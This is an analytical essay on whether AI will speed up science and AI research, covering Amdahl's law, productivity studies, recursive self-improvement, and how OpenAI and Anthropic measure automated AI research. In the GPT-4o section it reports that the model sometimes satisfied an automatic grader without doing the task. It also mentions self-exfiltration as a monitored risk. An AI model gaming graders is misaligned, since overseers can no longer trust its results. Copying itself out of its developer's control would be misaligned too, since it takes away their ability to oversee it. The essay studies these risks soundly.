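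Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, argue that bottlenecks will last in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy may only double in size, because people still want buildings and essays can't replace them. They apply the same reasoning to research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. AI can take over the summaries, but somebody still has to do the pipetting to get results for the next paper.

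They also quote Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished. Clancy concludes that if people cannot automate everything, "we get no acceleration at all". By acceleration he means growth that keeps getting faster, so his conclusion is consistent with the ten-month project, which got shorter but speeds up only once. After that, the experiments again limit how fast the work can go.

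Ramani and Wang add that much expertise has never been written down, and that regulation often delays technologies that already work. Some of their evidence is out of date. They thought it "telling" that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some time, but by late 2025 mathematicians were using GPT-5 to search the literature. The argument about pipetting doesn't depend on that evidence. They also don't accept that AI could clear the other obstacles by first automating AI research, because they expect many of the same obstacles there.

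Both sides agree that the pipetting limits the laboratory today, but they disagree about whether, and how soon, intelligence can make most of it unnecessary. The history of electricity offers some support to both. As Agrawal and colleagues recount, factory owners gained little when they first substituted electric motors for steam power. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned the factory floor around the new technology. Blekhman draws a similar lesson from the productivity paradox, the long delay between the spread of computers and any visible benefit in the productivity figures. Amdahl's law describes reasonably well what happens when one step of a fixed process speeds up, but it can't predict the effect of redesigning the process. Amodei's prediction depends on scientists redesigning their work in years rather than decades.

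### Whether faster production can slow science down

The worst result in Amdahl's formula is no gain, but the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could slow science down. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), they pointed out that the annual number of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. In 1970, for instance, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had appeared in the previous 20 years, and by 2015 only half had.

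One reason they give is that scientists can read only so many papers. When there are too many, scientists fall back on the ones everybody already cites and overlook unfamiliar ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. On this account, AI that makes papers easier to produce speeds up a step that wasn't causing the delay. It may also multiply mistakes. Older machine-learning methods had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and none of the more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI produced a clinically useful tool.

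Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that progress is much harder to measure than the number of papers. One study they rely on uses citations to judge how much a paper disrupted its field, and by that measure AlphaFold was not disruptive. The mechanism is still plausible. For example, the mathematicians now checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have less time for other people's proofs.

One reader objected that the essay answers the wrong claim. Narayanan and Kapoor open with AI leaders' predictions of cures for cancer and a century of progress in a decade, then discuss AI very much like the language models of July 2025. The leaders were talking about very different future systems. This is a good objection to the argument about errors, since a better system might make fewer errors and catch other people's, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want AI tools for finding mistakes. The objection is weaker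 against the argument about attention. A more capable AI could produce even more papers, and scientists would still have to decide which to read, unless they were willing to leave the reading and judging to AI too.

### Evidence from software, and from papers

Software developers have had capable AI help for longer than most scientists, and their output is countable. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but finished releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), downloads did not rise correspondingly.

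He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and found a 2.09-fold increase in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that other programmers usually review before accepting. It is closer to a finished product than a line of code is, but a developer can double the number of pull requests without doubling the number of useful features.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of coding's share of the work behind a release. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, that share would have been about 36%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. The estimate isn't very reliable, because the 180% increase in coding speed is the top of a range and releases vary in size. A team might also put more into each release instead of publishing more of them.

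Software should be one of the easier fields to speed up, since a programmer can often test a change within minutes, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. If programmers already lose much of the gain from faster coding to reviewing code and deciding what to build, laboratory scientists will probably gain less from faster thinking alone. Mathematics and research done entirely on computers are more like software. The comparison with software doesn't show what would happen if AI chose better experiments, because it only covers the effect of coding faster.

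The nearest equivalent to a pull request in science is a paper, and Agrawal and colleagues cite two large studies of how many papers scientists produce with AI. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The scientists who used AI may already have been more productive or better funded. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models posted between 36% and 60% more preprints, depending on the repository.

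The studies give mixed evidence on how varied the extra papers are. Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted research covered nearly 5% fewer topics, and that papers building on it engaged with one another 22% less. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. However, Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who searched the literature with AI drew on more diverse earlier work.

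## How the distinction applies to AI that does AI research

An AI researcher who finishes a study sooner with the help of AI might get a better AI out of it, whereas a biologist wouldn't. If a model helps its developer find a cheaper way to train models, the developer can put the savings into a more capable successor, which may help more with the next piece of research. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this feedback because it describes a single speed-up.

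This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can form the loop together, even if no program rewrites itself, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

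The effect of AI that does AI research depends on how large each productivity gain is relative to the one before. Suppose a new model makes a laboratory's research 10% more productive, the better model that results adds another 5%, and each later gain is half the previous one. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 20%. If each gain instead leads to another at least as large, they don't shrink. The table uses invented numbers and compounds the gains.

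| Each gain compared with the one before | First four gains | Productivity after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 1.2 times the original |
| Equal | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 times |
| A fifth larger | 10%, 12%, 14.4%, 17.3% | 9.5 times |

If every round takes the same time, equal gains produce steady growth, and only the last row speeds up.

In the feedback loop of AI research, the effect of an AI's contribution matters more than whether the work was routine or clever. Rewriting slow code is mundane, but if it frees enough computing power to train a better model, that model can help more with the next round of research. A brilliant theory of learning doesn't add to the loop if nobody can afford to test it. So a long run of mundane improvements could in principle have a transformative result.

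### GPT-4o's scores for machine-learning research

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on AI research tasks and reported the results under "model autonomy", one of the four categories of catastrophic risk in its Preparedness Framework. The category covers self-improvement and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. The card therefore treats faster AI research as a possible danger to monitor, although it treats faster science as a benefit.

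GPT-4o scored 95% on coding questions from OpenAI's interviews for research staff, but the measure, "pass@100", is generous. The model makes 100 attempts at each question, and the question counts as solved if at least one is right. A model with only a 3% chance of success on each attempt would still score about 95%, and somebody would have to find the few right answers among about 97 wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 61% on multiple-choice interview questions, where OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers.

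The other tests were harder. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real problems in open-source software projects by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. GPT-4o solved 19% with one attempt at each. It failed all ten trials on selected machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks in "autonomous replication and adaptation", such as setting up another language model on a rented server. It often completed individual steps but spent a long time on simple mistakes. In a few trials it satisfied the automatic grader by starting the right kind of web server without connecting a language model to it.

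METR separately ran GPT-4o on 86 longer tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. OpenAI rated the model's autonomy risk as low.

These scores are now out of date because AI systems have improved quickly. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and could do almost all of the benchmark's tasks fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

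### What the companies measure now

OpenAI made "AI self-improvement" a separate risk category in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The High threshold measures help with tasks, and an assistant that did only routine engineering might reach it. The first Critical criterion tests autonomy, and the second tests the overall pace of research.

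OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had built an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, even work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This differs from the distinction between mundane and transformative acceleration because it is mainly a measure of tasks. The definition leaves the choice of problem to people, and high-level planning still made up only a minimal share of what the company's coding agents wrote.

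OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. The figure counts how long agents run, so an agent that makes no progress all day adds as much to it as one that spends the day fixing a serious bug. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they replace. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

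Still, there are signs that AI is saving researchers time. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to coding agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is mundane acceleration of work that had been holding up experiments. But OpenAI does not expect overall progress to grow as fast as its use of AI, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

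Anthropic's index measures autonomy. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which, as Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains, means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5, where an AI would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy the solution by itself. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

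Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure clearly indicates that Anthropic delegates more work to Claude than it used to, but whether that work finishes sooner depends on the steps that follow. At Anthropic, code now has to wait for people to review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

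Anthropic tests for overall pace by judging whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the rate of progress. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company concluded that this had not happened. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the research without, in Anthropic's judgement, doubling the rate of progress.

Much of the companies' evidence on speed comes from asking staff how much more they get done. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6, casts doubt on such surveys because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI research accelerates substantially before anyone has fully automated it. A scale that ends at full autonomy could miss that acceleration.

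### Two papers the authors rejected

The companies' figures are weak evidence of whether agents can handle a research question with no fixed score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. People who had written the papers graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the input data for a model that works with tables and spreadsheets no longer resemble the data it is suited to.

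Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs for experiments. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found and fixed the fault, a kind of problem GPT-4o had failed to solve. Beforehand, eleven collaborators answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck on errors, and nine expected that they would.

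The papers were bad, however. Reviewers scored them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors first tried, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that its agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

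Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the runs. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but seldom reconsidered the experiment. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

This looks like the gap between routine engineering and "intelligence-driven" work that OpenAI's two terms describe. But the sample is tiny, with two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had also argued a year earlier that AI could slow science, so they were not neutral at the start. The group has released the reviews and plans to repeat the experiment with newer models.

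Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a larger uncertainty about how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from tasks with well-defined metrics, such as speeding up a training run, agents could contribute a great deal without writing a good paper. They already beat human experts on several such tasks.

### Whether the gains sustain themselves

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate how strong the loop is. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help find the next improvement. The authors call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers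 or chips. In simplified form, their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 6.5 comes from the historical relation between computing power and that score, and implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The return to research compares how fast algorithmic efficiency grows with how fast the effort put into it grows. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is set at 1. Algorithms about 15% better are worth roughly one more point, so the condition holds, with each point leading to the next, if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

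To estimate how close AI research is to that threshold, the paper uses the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. It assumes that AI gave engineers almost no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic staff reported in a survey. Productivity would then rise by 9% per point. Each point gained would lead to a little over half a point more, so the loop would resemble the fading row of the invented example. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point.

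The 15% threshold is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would rise to about 18%. The 9% may also understate the most recent value, because it is an average over a period in which the models became much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening.

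Even full automation would not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good thought was certain to follow. Improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. And if AI improves only part of the training process, the other parts soon limit progress (Amdahl's law), and the result is a temporary "growth spurt".

The gains might also be narrow. Agents could become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without getting much better at messier work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes what it calls almost the default story of AI progress, that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they allow that a narrow system might discover something like a far more efficient way to learn. For science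 as a whole, a narrow acceleration could mean rapid progress in mathematics and computational chemistry while fieldwork and clinical trials continued much as before.

### Amodei and Naam

Dario Amodei believes AI is already speeding up AI progress. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and called for regulation and a slower pace of development. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, is unconvinced. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", from the same month, he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

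OpenAI's records of daily use seem to support Amodei's view more. Agents' success rates on the tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. But researchers choose what to delegate and step in when an agent goes wrong, so some of the improvement may come from people learning to use the agents well. A fixed set of test tasks removes that effect but is less like daily work.

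Amodei and Naam could both be right. If each gain leads to a further gain half as large, the loop has started in Amodei's sense, but its effect on the overall pace would be hard to see, particularly while companies are also buying more chips and hiring more people. Naam's evidence counts against an explosion happening now, but it is much weaker evidence against one in two years.

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast was about autonomy, which need not bring the faster pace METR asked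 about, since an AI might build its successor no faster than people would have.

### Computing power for experiments

Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. To find out whether a change to the training process helps, a laboratory usually has to train a model with it. If agents propose 100 promising changes a day and the laboratory has enough chips to test only five, raising that to 200 won't help. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other development work.

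Better judgement might compensate for the shortage by picking the right five. Some evidence suggests that models are improving at this. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested stopped exploring even though they had money left, so more computing power would probably not have saved their papers.

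Small experiments use fewer chips, but their results may not hold for large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5-fold for small models. If the best ideas help only very large models, then testing and using better ideas will take more chips. In the extreme case, capabilities would stop improving once computing power stopped growing, even if the algorithms kept getting better.

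OpenAI describes computing power as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers readily find uses for spare chips. Under its security restrictions in August 2026, the computing power OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning with its Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in one week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Agents also need chips, and a chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

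More capable models can also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This feedback loop is slower because it depends on power stations and building permits. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

Nobody yet knows how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of researchers' time and computing power, though this would be expensive. A much cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing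 power, and with both.
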